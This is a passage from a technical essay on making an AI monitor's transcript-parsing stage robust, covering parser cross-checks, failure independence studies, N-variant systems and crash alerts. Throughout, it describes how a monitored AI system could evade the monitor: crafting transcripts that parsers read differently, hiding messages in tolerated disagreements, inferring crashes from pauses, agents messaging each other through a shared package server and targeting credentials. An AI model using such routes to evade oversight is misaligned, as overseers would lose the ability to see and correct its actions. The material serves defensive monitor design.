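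### Majority voting or an alarm on any disagreement

When the parsers return different records, a monitor can accept the one that most of them returned, or it can raise an alarm. Majority voting keeps the monitor running when a parser crashes or makes an isolated mistake, but an attacker then needs the same false record from only two of three parsers, or three of five. Under the alarm policy, the attacker needs it from all of them.

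Voting also favours the most common interpretation, whether or not it is right. In the duplicate-key example, a third parser that kept the first value would outvote parser B, and the monitor would record `ls /data` while the shell tool ran `cat /keys`. The result can depend heavily on which parsers take part. Möller and colleagues had all 1,540 groups of three from their 22 parsers vote on whether an input exposed a difference. About 62% of the groups gave a different answer from the full set at least once.

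A large majority can also be wrong. Tom's Hardware's *Zombie ZIP vulnerability lets compressed malware leisurely stroll past 95% of antivirus* (2026) reports on a type of zip archive that hid malware from about 95% of antivirus programs, so a majority vote among those programs would have cleared the archive.

A policy that keeps the system running makes more sense for a service whose users need an immediate answer. *Highly Available Blockchain Nodes With N-Version Design* (Ron, Soto-Valero and colleagues, 2023) combines four programs that give access to the Ethereum blockchain. The system sends each request to the program with the best record of successful answers and tries the next one if the answer is late, malformed or out of date. In a test that made system calls fail at random, the best single program was fully available 84.7% of the time, and the combination 98.5%. But the system returns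 the first answer that passes its checks without comparing it with the other programs' answers, so it would return a false answer in the correct format.

An AI monitor can usually tolerate a delayed transcript, but a false record could hide the action the monitor exists to detect. Raising an alarm on any disagreement therefore suits it better. This policy misses a false record only when all the parsers return the same wrong result (a common-mode failure), and the chance of that depends on how independently the parsers fail.

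The cost is more false alarms. A designer can estimate their number in advance with a measure from Harrand and colleagues. The distance between two parsers A and B on a collection of files C is

d(A, B) = (number of files in C on which A and B behave differently) / (number of files in C).

For a monitor, C would be a set of past transcripts known to be harmless, and "behave differently" would mean returning different records. An alarm occurs only if at least one parser differs from A, so with three parsers A, B and C′, the false-alarm rate is at most d(A, B) + d(A, C′). If these distances are 0.2% and 0.3%, then at most 50 of 10,000 harmless transcripts cause an alarm. Checking 50 transcripts at five minutes each would take a reviewer a little over four hours.

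If operators ignore a kind of disagreement because it has proved harmless before, the monitored system can hide a message in a difference of that kind. It is better to correct the conversion code or replace the parser that causes the disagreement.

A monitor that can't wait for a reviewer can score each conflicting record and act on the most suspicious score. In the example, it would respond to `cat /keys` even if nine out of ten parsers reported `ls /data`. It should still raise the alarm, since the disagreement may itself be evidence of an attack.

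### The ruby-saml login bypass

Using two parsers without comparing their results can be less safe than using one. In 2025, GitHub's *Sign in as anyone* described such a case in ruby-saml, a library for logging in to an application through an organisation's central login server. The server sends the application an XML document through the user's browser, so the document needs a signature to stop the user from changing it.

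The document contains an assertion, which identifies the user. A separate signature element contains a hash of the assertion, and the login server signs the part of that element that holds the hash. The application therefore has to check that the assertion matches the hash and that the signature is valid for the part containing that same hash.

The library used one parser, REXML, to read the hash and the signature, and another, Nokogiri, to read the assertion and the signed part. Its developers had apparently added Nokogiri for functions that REXML lacked. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-25291*, the two could build entirely different document structures from the same XML.

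Two researchers independently noticed that an attacker could exploit this by making each parser find a different signature element. The signature check passed because the signed part that Nokogiri found was genuine. The hash check passed because the forged assertion matched the unsigned hash that REXML found. Anyone with one valid signature from the organisation could log in as any of its users. This attack would have failed with a single parser, because both checks would have used the same signature element.

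The researchers built working attacks from two different parser differentials, and the second defeated the planned fixes for the first. GitHub therefore considers the missing connection between the two checks a more fundamental mistake. The library would have been safe from this attack, even with two parsers, if it had taken the hash from the signed part it had already extracted.

The fixed version, released in March 2025, kept both parsers because removing one would have broken programs that relied on it. Vulners' *CVE-2025-66567 ruby-saml has a SAML authentication bypass due to namespace handling* records that version 1.12.4 still allowed a bypass because the fix was incomplete.

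The same mistake is easy to make in a monitor. Its rules might run on the output of one JSON parser while the review page parses the stored original with another. An agent could then write a transcript that gives a harmless command in the first parser and a different one in the second, or the reverse. To prevent this, all later stages should work from the records that passed the comparison.

In at least one of the attacks, Nokogiri had also detected errors in the document but only stored them in a list that the library never checked. A worker should report its parser's warnings to the comparator, which can treat them as grounds for quarantine.

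### How a cross-check complements a sandbox

The sandbox protects the system around the parser, but a captured worker can still return a false record from inside it. The cross-check catches this because the false record will differ from those of the other parsers.

Conversely, a captured worker can return the correct record while it does something else, such as looking for credentials or attacking the kernel. All N records then match, so the comparator raises no alarm. At Hugging Face, the agents targeted the workers' credentials and network access, so comparing the workers' output would probably not have stopped them.

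Some attacks work even when the monitor's parsers have no flaws. Sassaman and colleagues describe one on the certificates that prove a website's identity. The attacker requested a certificate for a name in which a null character separated "www.paypal.com" from the attacker's own domain. The certificate authority read the whole name correctly and issued the certificate. Some browsers stopped reading at the null character and accepted the certificate as PayPal's. Several correct parsers at the certificate authority would have agreed, because the misreading happened in the browser. A monitor's cross-check would miss this kind of attack too, unless it includes the parser of the tool that acts on the data.

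*NEZHA*, a tool that Petsios and others built in 2017 to find differences between programs, exposed a similar problem in antivirus software. It found 778 new discrepancies between programs that read various formats, including two that let malicious files evade the scanner ClamAV.

A cross-check also doesn't cover information that the typed records leave out, such as the metadata of a screenshot.

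### N-variant systems

If a format has only one parser, writing others independently takes a lot of work. N-variant systems, which Cox and others proposed in 2006, instead run automatically varied copies of a single program. The copies have the same source code and behave the same way on normal input, but they differ in details such as the memory addresses of their code and data. An exploit that depends on a particular address works in at most some of the copies, and the others crash or do something different.

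*DMON* (Voulimeneas, Parzefall and colleagues, 2019) counts more than a dozen such systems since 2006. Most run the copies in lock-step. Whenever a copy makes a system call, the system pauses it until the others reach the same point, then compares the calls and their arguments. If they match, one copy, the leader, performs any input or output and the others receive its results. Otherwise, the system stops all the copies.

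Copies on one machine still resemble each other in ways an attacker can use. Some exploits rely only on the distances between pieces of code, or on how the program represents its data, and these can stay the same when the addresses change. FORCEDENTRY worked out the phone's memory layout inside the decoder, so it might also have adapted to each copy's addresses. DMON makes such attacks harder by running the copies on different types of processor, x86-64 and ARMv8, which have different machine instructions and conventions for arranging data. It needs explicit rules to allow for the harmless differences this creates, such as different numbers for the same system call.

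The two methods reveal different flaws:

| Flaw or attack | Separately written parsers | Varied copies of one parser |
|---|---|---|
| Memory corruption that depends on fixed addresses | Revealed if it changes one parser's record | Usually revealed |
| Logic flaw in one parser | Revealed if it changes the record | Missed, because every copy has it |
| Ambiguity in the format | Revealed if the parsers resolve it differently | Missed |
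| Captured parser that returns the correct record but acts elsewhere | Missed | Revealed if the copies make different system calls |
| Error in a specification that every parser follows | Missed | Missed |

Most of the recent flaws in AI tools have been logic flaws, so separately written parsers are more useful than varied copies for a monitor's text formats. Varied copies are a reasonable addition for an image decoder in C that has no good alternative. Lock-step comparison should add relatively little overhead there, because a decoder in a strict sandbox makes few system calls.

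### The extra code exposed to attack

Each additional parser gives the monitored system more code to attack. Sassaman and colleagues raise a similar objection to intrusion detectors, which have to repeat much of the work of the programs they protect and may add "exploitable bugs of [their] own".

Running more parsers raises the chance that an attacker escapes a sandbox. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of taking over any given parser, and a captured worker has a 1% chance of escaping its sandbox. With one parser, the chance of an escape is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.1%. With three parsers whose risks are independent, the chance of at least one escape is 1 − 0.999³, or about 0.3%.

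The chance of a false record falls much more, because the attacker has to take over all three parsers with one transcript. If the parsers fail independently, the chance drops from 10% with one parser to 0.1³ = 0.1% with three. That assumption may be too optimistic, but the risk would still be lower than with one parser unless every attack that worked on one also worked on the other two.

The calculation assumes that each parser runs in its own sandbox. If the three parsers ran in the same process, an attacker who took over any of them could change all three records. The cross-check would then be worse than using a single parser, because it would add two parsers to attack and matching records would be no evidence that the records were correct. Each worker therefore needs its own memory, user identity and output channel.

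A designer can also choose additional parsers that add little risk. For example, a second parser written in Rust adds far less exposure to memory corruption than one written in C. However, the alarm policy makes stoppages easier to cause, because a crash in any of the N parsers quarantines the transcript.

Running several parsers can use noticeably more memory. You et al. estimate that their 50 zip parsers used about 60 GB at peak, or 1.2 GB each, but their tests involved large batches of unusual archives. Three parsers for ordinary transcripts should need much less than 4 GB.

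### The comparator as a single point of failure

All N records pass through the comparator, so an attacker who controls it can ignore the parsers' results and pass on any record. The comparator also reads the output of workers that may already be under attack. It should therefore only read each record's length, check it against the limit, and compare the bytes. It doesn't need to parse JSON or decode images. A verified parser can handle the fixed header fields.

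A monitor shouldn't use a general-purpose parser to put parser outputs into a common form before comparing them. Möller and colleagues used three parsers for this step in their comparison tool, and they found that one of them, json.h, can turn valid JSON into invalid JSON.

A comparator can also have the same flaw as ruby-saml. Each worker might send its records with a hash, and the comparator might save time by comparing only the hashes and passing on the first worker's records. An attacker who controlled the first worker could then send false records with the hash of the correct ones. To prevent this, the comparator must compare the bytes it passes on or compute the hashes itself.

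Isolating the comparing code from the parser workers also matters. Voulimeneas and colleagues note that some N-variant systems place this code in the same memory as the programs it checks, which makes it faster but gives up the isolation between them. DMON runs it in a separate process. A transcript parser returns its records once, so a monitor would gain little speed from sharing memory.

Designers could run two separately written comparators and require both to accept a transcript. Some code would still have to combine their answers, but it would read only two yes-or-no values and could be a few lines long. An operator can regularly send a test transcript with a duplicate key that the parsers are known to read differently. If this raises no alarm, the cross-check has stopped working.

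## Whether different parsers fail independently

The value of a cross-check depends on how often separately written parsers make the same mistake. The earlier estimate for three parsers assumed that they fail independently, meaning that one parser's failure doesn't make the others more likely to fail. Researchers tested this assumption in two similar experiments, published in 1986 and 2026, and found it false both times, although the second experiment also showed that extra versions can still help.

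### The independence formula

Suppose each of three parsers fails on a given transcript with probability p. A majority vote goes wrong when at least two of them fail. If the failures are independent, the probability of this is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 3p².

The first term covers the three ways exactly two parsers can fail, and the second covers the case where all three fail. With p = 0.001, the majority fails on about three transcripts in a million. If the monitor raises an alarm on any disagreement, a false record gets through only when all three parsers fail, which has probability p³, or one in a billion. Even then, the three records may be wrong in different ways, which the comparison would catch.

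### Knight and Leveson's experiment

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) asked 27 students at two American universities to write the same program. It had to apply 15 conditions, many of them geometric, to simulated radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked independently, all using the same specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug.

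Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson drew a new set for each one, because a single set could have filtered the same faults out of all of them. They then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared each program's 241 output values with those of a trusted reference program.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when about 127 would be expected if they failed independently, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

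Programmers who studied at different universities still wrote programs that failed on the same inputs. One program from Virginia failed on 71 inputs, and two programs from California also failed on all 71. A vote among those three programs could not have produced a correct answer on any of those inputs.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. The shared faults were generally more obscure than the others. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the same answer in exact arithmetic but not with rounded numbers. More than one student forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. This mistake made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37 of the same inputs. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the students' mathematics rather than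 the specification.

Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about it. The study's original claim was fairly narrow and concerned one problem and programs of 327 to 1,004 lines. Knight and Leveson concluded that calculations based on independence can overestimate the reliability of N-version programming, not that the method never works.

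### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain why programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. Imagine everyone who might write a particular program. Let θ(x) be the fraction of them whose program would fail on input x. The average of θ(x) over all inputs, weighted by how often each input occurs, is the failure probability p of a randomly chosen program. Two randomly chosen programs both fail on x with probability θ(x)², so over all inputs

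P(both fail) = average of θ² = p² + variance of θ.

The result equals p², the value for independent failures, only if the variance is zero, meaning every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee think this is unlikely for most software. A parser's inputs certainly vary in difficulty, since a plain sentence is much easier to read correctly than deeply nested data with duplicate keys.

For example, suppose 99% of transcripts are easy and no parser misreads them. The other 1% are hard, and each parser has a 10% chance of misreading any given one. A single parser then misreads 0.1% of all transcripts, the same rate as in the calculation with p = 0.001.

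| Event | If all transcripts are equally hard | If 1% are hard and the rest are easy |
|---|---|---|
| One given parser fails | 1,000 per million | 1,000 per million |
| At least two of three fail | 3 per million | 280 per million |
| All three fail | 0.001 per million | 10 per million |

The hard transcripts make a majority failure about 93 times as likely and a failure of all three parsers 10,000 times as likely. All three still fail together far less often than one fails alone.

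Eckhardt and Lee give an example in which versions fail on an average of 2 in 10,000 inputs. If the versions failed independently, a majority vote among five would fail less than once in a billion inputs. In their model, it takes 17 versions to reach that rate. They also show that adding versions can make a majority vote worse if more than half of all programmers' versions would fail on some of the same inputs. Raising an alarm on any disagreement, instead of taking a majority vote, avoids this problem.

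These results describe versions chosen at random. If two particular programs fail on entirely different inputs, they fail together less often than independent programs would. A designer who tests many parsers and picks a good combination may therefore get more protection than the average suggests.

### The 2026 experiment with coding agents

Coding agents have made extra versions much cheaper to produce. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI systems in place of students. It used five agent programs (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) with a total of 23 models. Each combination wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, for a total of 69 configurations. The agents received the original specification, 15 worked examples and a function for comparing rounded numbers.

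Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. Twelve of the others never produced the required program, five crashed and four gave wrong answers. Ron and colleagues then ran the 48 versions that passed on the same million random inputs. Twenty-seven never failed, and the worst failed 10,469 times.

Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115.36 expected if they failed independently. Using different agents or languages gave limited protection. Of the 158 pairs of versions from different agents in which both versions failed at least once, 87 were pairs in which both versions failed on exactly the same inputs. Shape of Code gives slightly different counts for the individual languages but also finds far more shared failures than expected.

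Most of the shared failures came from one geometric mistake. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but sometimes a smaller circle can contain them. For the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 2.5, while a circle of radius 2 centred on (2, 0) contains them all. If the given radius is 2.2, a program with this mistake wrongly reports that the points don't fit.

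Ron and colleagues trace most of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Some conditions about angles were ambiguous because two readings that agree in exact arithmetic gave different answers after rounding. The circle mistake looks more like the gaps in mathematical knowledge that Knight and Leveson found, so a clearer specification might not have prevented it.

Ron and colleagues also formed all 17,296 possible groups of three versions and had each group vote. The mean number of failures per million inputs fell from 387.44 for single versions to 130.99 for groups of three. The worst group failed 419 times, far fewer than the worst single version.

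The formula 3p² predicts a much larger improvement. The single-version mean gives p = 387.44 / 1,000,000 = 0.00038744, so

3p² = 3 × 0.00038744² ≈ 0.00000045,

or about 0.45 majority failures per million. The actual figure of 130.99 is about 290 times as high.

The versions' failure rates differ widely, so their mean is a crude value for p. But even with each version's own rate, independence predicts too few majority failures. The 48 versions form 1,128 pairs, so the 115.36 expected shared failures come to about 0.1 per pair. A group of three contains three pairs, so independence would predict only about 0.3 majority failures per million.

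The gap comes from the shared mistake. The published figures fit a pattern in which 18 of the 48 versions fail on the same 419 inputs. Any group containing at least two of those 18 would then lose the vote on all 419 inputs. There are 5,406 such groups, or 31% of the total. Their failures alone would produce a mean of 130.96 across all groups, almost exactly the reported figure.

On the same assumption, if the cross-check raises an alarm on any disagreement, a false answer could pass only if all three versions were among the 18. This is true of 816 groups, or 4.7%, and gives a mean of about 20 undetected failures per million. The alarm policy would therefore miss about 5% as many failures as a single version, compared with about 34% for majority voting.

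The experiment covers one problem, and each configuration produced only one program. More than half of the single versions also never failed in these tests, so a designer who could identify one of them would gain nothing from the other two on such inputs. Using several versions mainly protected against choosing a bad one. Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues likewise treat diversity as a way to reduce risk when designers do not know how dependable each version will be (*Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk*).

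### Inputs chosen by an attacker

Both experiments used random inputs, and Eckhardt and Lee's averages depend on how often each input occurs, but an attacker can send the same rare input every time. If even one transcript makes all the parsers return the same false record, the cross-check's protection depends on how hard that transcript is to find.

Suppose three parsers all produce the same false record for one in a billion random transcripts. That rate would be excellent for ordinary traffic, but an attacker who has copies of the parsers and can test 10,000 transcripts a second could try a billion in about 28 hours. A search that concentrates on unusual features of the format would probably be much faster. In one day, Möller and colleagues' tool found tens of thousands of inputs that JSON parsers read differently, and a similar tool could look for inputs they misread in the same way.

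*Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) argues that probabilities are still useful against deliberate attacks, because the defender does not know when an attack will succeed and the attacker does not fully know the system. It suggests measuring security by quantities such as the expected time to the first successful intrusion. For a cross-check, the relevant measure is the effort an attacker needs to find a false record that every parser accepts.

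A one-way link makes more work for the attacker by hiding which attempts raised an alarm, but the attacker can still practise on copies of the parsers. Keeping the choice of parsers secret from the monitored system also helps. A designer shouldn't rely on it, though, because most formats have only a few popular parsers and an attacker can prepare for all of them.

The two experiments also measured only wrong answers and crashes, so they give little information about exploitable memory flaws. Programmers can share a misunderstanding, for example of the format, and so produce the same wrong answers in different programming languages, as happened with the circle mistake. A memory exploit depends on details that usually differ between programs, such as buffer sizes and memory layout. An input that gives an attacker control of one parser may only crash another, and Rust or Python code may reject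 it. Memory exploits are therefore probably less correlated than misreadings, unless the parsers share the vulnerable code.

### Hidden common parts

Parsers with different names can share much of the same code. Two zip parsers may both use zlib, and two JSON parsers may use the same library to convert character encodings. A flaw in the shared library would affect both parsers.

Workers on one machine also share its kernel, so an attacker who escapes from one sandbox may gain control of the comparator too. Separate virtual machines help, but separate physical machines give better protection, especially if they run different operating systems. *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (Baudry and Monperrus, 2014) describes a study by Garcia and others of security bugs in several operating systems, which found that diversity helps in building intrusion-tolerant systems.

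Different parsers may also share a compiler. *Galápagos* (Ron, Gaspar and colleagues, 2024) reports that Clang had 340 unresolved reports of bugs that produce incorrect machine code, and GCC had 47. One such bug in Clang made a short program print −1 instead of −3 without any warning. The paper's tool, also called Galápagos, uses a language model to rewrite a function and then proves that each new version is equivalent to the original. From 30 functions, it produced 126 versions that remained distinct after compilation.

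The tool can protect a program against compiler errors, but the versions it produces keep every logic flaw in the original function because the proof requires them to behave identically. Parser versions made this way would be more like the varied copies in an N-variant system than separately written parsers.

The parsers also usually follow the same specification, so they share any error in it. Using two specifications can reduce this risk. Knight and Leveson describe a project in which Ramamoorthy and others had two specifications written independently in a formal language, then checked mathematically that they agreed before any programming began. In another project, one person wrote three specifications in different languages, so that person's misunderstanding could still appear in all three.

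The same problem arises when one family of AI models writes all the parsers. Ron and colleagues list shared training data and overlapping model lineages as factors that could have affected their results. Their experiment shows that changing the model does not guarantee independent failures, and there is even less reason to expect them when the models come from one family.

The risk is greatest if that family also includes the monitored system. It might guess what mistakes a related model would make, or write its own versions of the parser and look for flaws in them. If it wrote the monitor's parsers, it could deliberately put the same flaw in all of them. Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini model supply-chain risks alongside the effort an adversary needs in *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*. The designer of a monitor should similarly consider who supplied each version as well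 as how the versions differ.

### Evidence from antivirus engines

Antivirus products offer a more realistic test because many companies have built separate programs for the same security task. Gashi, Stankovic and colleagues (2009), in *An Experimental Study of Diversity with Off-The-Shelf AntiVirus Engines*, collected 1,599 malware samples from decoy machines over 178 days in 2008. They tested each sample on 32 engines every day for at least 30 days, using VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus engines.

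No sample escaped all 32 engines. The hardest one got past 21 of them at least once, and at most one sample was caught by every engine. The engines differed greatly in quality. The best missed only one sample, while about 12% of all individual tests ended in a miss. Combining several engines could therefore help a user who doesn't know which is best.

The engines also sometimes stopped detecting samples they had previously caught, and one did so with 586 samples. In an example from Gashi and colleagues, two engines each detected a sample on most days but missed it on several. Both missed it on the same day only once, so using them together would have given almost continuous protection.

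*Diversity for Security*, a follow-up by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, describes the detection gains suggested by this data as significant. Baudry and Monperrus also report on a system by Oberheide and others that sent suspicious files to several antivirus engines. The system detected 98% of 7,220 malicious samples and did better than a single engine in 35% of cases.

These results support using diverse tools, but they probably overstate the protection against an attacker who has prepared for the whole set. The samples came from attacks that were spreading across the Internet, and the attackers had no particular reason to defeat 32 engines at once. Results can be much worse when a file exploits an assumption that many programs share, as with the "Zombie ZIP" archives, which about 95% of antivirus programs missed. Many of the 1,599 samples were also close relatives. Gashi and colleagues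 could group all 1,054 samples that appeared only once into 81 families.

VirusTotal also sends every vendor the samples that few engines detect, so one company's discovery can improve the others' products. This sharing raises detection rates but makes the engines less independent. Gashi and colleagues tested only malicious files, so their study doesn't show how many false alarms a combination of engines would cause.

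In another study described by Baudry and Monperrus, Totel and others ran three different web servers on three operating systems and compared their responses to 800,000 requests from a university website, about 1% of which could have been harmful. The comparison produced few false alarms. To avoid false alarms, the servers had to give matching responses to ordinary requests, much as a monitor's parsers have to return matching records for ordinary transcripts.

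### Ways to make parsers more diverse

"Separation", one of three approaches that Littlewood and Strigini distinguish, means keeping the versions away from common causes of failure. For a monitor, the parsers should have different authors, decompressors and text libraries, and run on different kernels where the budget allows. The designer can list every library that handles the transcript's bytes and reject any pair of parsers that share one. The list has to include the C libraries inside Python packages and any code that one project copied from another.

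Separation cannot remove every common influence, because all the parsers read the same transcripts. "Forced diversity" makes the versions respond to that influence differently. A designer could require one parser to process a transcript in a single pass and another to build a complete tree before producing records. One could also be generated from a formal grammar and the other written by hand. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to versions developed by different methods and found that using different methods lowers the probability of simultaneous failure.

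"Tailored diversity" means choosing versions using knowledge of each one's weaknesses. If the first parser is the one inside the shell tool, it reads commands as the tool does but may tolerate malformed input. A good second parser would be a strict one in a memory-safe language, or a verified one if the format is simple enough, because it would make up for the first parser's weaknesses. Two tolerant C parsers with similar histories would be a worse choice, even if they were developed independently.

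Coding agents make forced diversity easier, but they need different instructions as well as different underlying models. The agents in the 2026 experiment all received the same specification with no suggested algorithm, and many chose the same wrong one. A designer can assign each agent a different parsing method and a separately written specification. At least one version should come from a source unrelated to the monitored system, such as an established library or a human programmer.

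### Measuring shared failures

Parsers that agree may all be wrong, so a monitor's designer needs to know the correct answer for each test. Knight and Leveson point out that two earlier experiments accepted an output as correct whenever both versions agreed, which could hide errors that both versions made. The designer can avoid this by generating the records first, writing them out as a transcript and checking whether each parser recovers them.

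The simplest measure compares the number of shared failures with the number expected if the parsers failed independently. If two parsers fail on a and b of n random tests, that expected number is ab/n. For example, if they fail on 100 and 200 of one million tests, the expected number is 100 × 200 / 1,000,000 = 0.02. If they share 40 failures, they fail together 2,000 times as often as expected. The second parser would still expose 60 of the first parser's 100 failures, and this proportion is more useful for deciding whether to include the second parser.

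Small sets of random tests miss important faults. A version that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests, which explains how the circle mistake survived the acceptance test so often. The designer should therefore concentrate tests on hard cases, such as duplicate keys, unusual encodings and sizes just above or below a limit. These results should be kept separate from the random ones, because failure rates on hard cases do not show how often a parser fails on ordinary traffic.

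Old vulnerabilities are another source of hard cases. For each known flaw in one parser, the designer can run the input that triggers it through the others and note whether they return the correct record, crash or return the same false record. Security researchers can then spend a fixed amount of time looking for a transcript that makes every parser return the same false record. The time they take to find one gives a rough estimate of the effort an attacker would need, although a capable AI system may search faster.

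Even a long test without shared failures only puts an upper limit on how often they occur. If a million random tests produce no shared failure, the true rate could still be as high as three in a million at 95% confidence. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a billion would take about three billion tests without a shared failure. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software requires.

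The measurements also become outdated. A new release may add a shared library or bring back an old bug, and antivirus engines have lost detections they previously made. The designer should repeat the tests and check the list of libraries whenever a parser changes.

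## Alerts on crashes and abnormal behaviour

Signs that a transcript has disturbed the ingestion stage include crashes, blocked system calls, missing records and disagreements between parsers. The supervisor can record most of these with little extra work, because it already starts, limits and stops every worker. An alert can't undo an attack, but attackers often fail before they succeed, and an alert on a failed attempt can give the operator time to respond.

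### The signals and their likely causes

Ordinary faults can cause every one of these signals, so none of them proves an attack.

| Signal | Possible harmless cause | Possible hostile cause |
|---|---|---|
| The worker dies from a memory fault | Bug in the parser, faulty hardware | Failed memory-corruption exploit |
| The worker stops itself after an internal check fails | Bug in the parser | Exploit that a memory-safe language or hardened allocator blocked |
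| The sandbox blocks a system call | New library version that needs another call | Hostile code running in the worker |
| The worker reaches its time or memory limit | Unusually long transcript | Archive that expands enormously |
| The parser rejects the input | Changed transcript format | Attempt to hide an action or find a flaw |
| The parsers disagree | Very large number, duplicate key | Input that misleads one parser, or a captured worker |
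| A sequence number is missing | Message lost on the link | Removal of a record |

The supervisor should record why a worker died. A worker that exceeded its memory limit has probably read a large file, whereas a memory fault points to a bug that an attacker might exploit.

A blocked system call is usually the strongest of these signals, because a parser needs few calls once it has loaded. Developers can first run the filter in a mode that only logs unlisted calls, as Apple did with BlastDoor, and give the parser harmless transcripts until the list of allowed calls is complete. They then need to switch to blocking, because a filter that only logs lets hostile code keep running.

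A gap in the sequence numbers reveals a dropped event only if the attacker can't choose the numbers. In the record schema described earlier, the worker numbers the events, so a captured worker can leave one out and renumber the rest. Software on the sending side, outside the monitored system's control, should number the transcripts and record how many events each contains. It should also send a short status message at regular intervals. Otherwise, the monitor can't distinguish a lost final transcript from a system that has no new transcripts to send.

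A monitor behind a one-way link can't send a request for a missing transcript, so the sender may need to transmit everything twice. If the link loses one message in 10,000 and the losses are independent, it will lose both copies of about one message in 100 million.

### Why failed exploits often crash the parser

A memory-corruption exploit usually depends on details of the target, such as the version of a library or the address of a piece of code. If the exploit has one detail wrong, the target program may try to use an address with no memory mapped to it, and the operating system then terminates the program. For example, John Lambert, who studied failed exploits at Microsoft, said on the hacking podcast Darknet Diaries that an exploit for the English version of Windows may fail on the Chinese version because the two differ slightly internally.

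Address randomisation makes such failures more common, so it helps with detection as well as prevention.

Logic flaws, like the one in Xinference, do not cause a program to crash. Crash alerts are therefore most useful for decoders written in C or C++. A blocked system call or a disagreement between parsers is more likely to expose a logic flaw.

### What repeated crashes reveal to the attacker

An attacker can learn from crashes too. In *A Brief History of iMessage Exploitation*, Groß and Beer explain that in 2019 an iPhone sent a delivery receipt after handling a message, but not if the message crashed the process. An attacker could therefore use each message to learn the answer to one yes-or-no question about the phone's memory.

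Twenty such answers can distinguish 2²⁰ possibilities, or about a million. Groß and Beer estimate that an attacker needed 20 to 30 messages to find the system libraries. The answers remained valid from one crash to the next because iOS chose the libraries' location only when the phone started. Groß (2020) released code that could find the location within a couple of minutes.

Apple responded with several changes in iOS 14, which Groß later examined. When a message crashed BlastDoor, the phone sent Apple's servers a notice with the message's unique identifier. Groß couldn't determine what Apple did with these notices, but he thought they would give it a fairly clear signal of repeated guessing and a weaker one of individual failed exploits. A monitor's crash alert should similarly include the transcript number and hash, so that an investigator can find the exact bytes.

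iOS 14 also moved the libraries to a new random location after a crash that suggested someone was searching for them. The attacker's earlier answers then no longer applied. Protection for other companies' apps was weaker. If such an app restarted within two minutes of a crash, it could get the same memory layout again.

The third change was a delay before each restart, which doubled after repeated crashes up to a maximum of 20 minutes. With a fixed delay of 10 seconds, 20 crashes cost an attacker 200 seconds, or a little over three minutes. If the delay starts at 10 seconds and doubles each time, the total is

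10 + 20 + 40 + 80 + 160 + 320 + 640 + (13 × 1,200) = 16,870 seconds,

or about 4.7 hours. In Groß's test, the first three delays were all 10 seconds before the doubling began, which gives a total of about 4.0 hours.

These totals assume that every attempt causes a crash, but in an efficient search about half would not. With the delays Groß measured, ten crashes would take only about 42 minutes, if the delay never reset. The new memory layout defeats the search, and the delays mainly give someone time to react.

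Without the search, the attacker has to guess where the libraries are. If they could be in any of 65,536 places and move after every crash, a correct guess takes 65,536 attempts on average. That is 7.6 days at 10 seconds per attempt, but about two and a half years at 20 minutes per attempt.

A monitor that starts a fresh worker for each transcript already gives each worker a new memory layout, unless it starts workers by copying a running process or restoring a snapshot. Any restart delay should apply only to the monitored system whose transcript caused the crash. A shared delay would let one hostile system hold up the transcripts of all the others.

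### What a one-way link changes

A one-way link carries no delivery receipts, so the sender can't use them to detect a crash. But the reaction to a crash may still reveal it. If an operator pauses the run each time the parser crashes, the monitored system can infer the crash from the pause, just as an iPhone attacker inferred one from a missing receipt.

The operator can limit this leak by keeping the run stopped until someone has examined the transcript, so that the attacker triggers an investigation each time it gets an answer. However, other runs of the same model may notice the pause. OpenAI found that its agents had used a shared package server to post messages to each other, so a hostile group of agents might be able to pool what they learned from separate pauses.

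If the connection allows replies, the monitor should acknowledge a transcript as soon as the supervisor has stored the bytes, before any parser reads them. When Apple moved parsing into BlastDoor, it similarly separated the process that crashed from the one that sent the receipt. In Groß's tests, Apple's servers also began sending receipts for messages the phone had not yet processed. He thought this might be meant to confuse attackers but couldn't confirm it.

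Hiding crashes doesn't stop an exploit that needs no feedback, such as FORCEDENTRY.

### How crash reports exposed MS08-067

Microsoft has used crash data to discover attacks that nobody had reported. Windows Error Reporting sends details of a crash to the company if the user agrees. *Debugging in the (Very) Large* (Glerum, Kinshumann and colleagues, 2009) states that the system collected billions of reports in ten years from a base of a billion machines. It sorts the reports into groups automatically, so engineers don't have to read every one.

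Lambert recognised the value of these reports for security in 2007, after a customer told Microsoft about an attack on the DNS server in Windows. That server hardly ever crashed, and when Lambert and other engineers looked at the incoming crash reports, they found that all of them came from attacks. Microsoft could therefore have discovered the problem much earlier.

On 25 September 2008, he opened a report from a Windows service that had already crashed millions of times because worms were still exploiting a flaw from 2006. This report contained attack code that used a technique he had never seen in exploits for the old flaw. The machine also had the corrected version of the library, so the old flaw couldn't be responsible.

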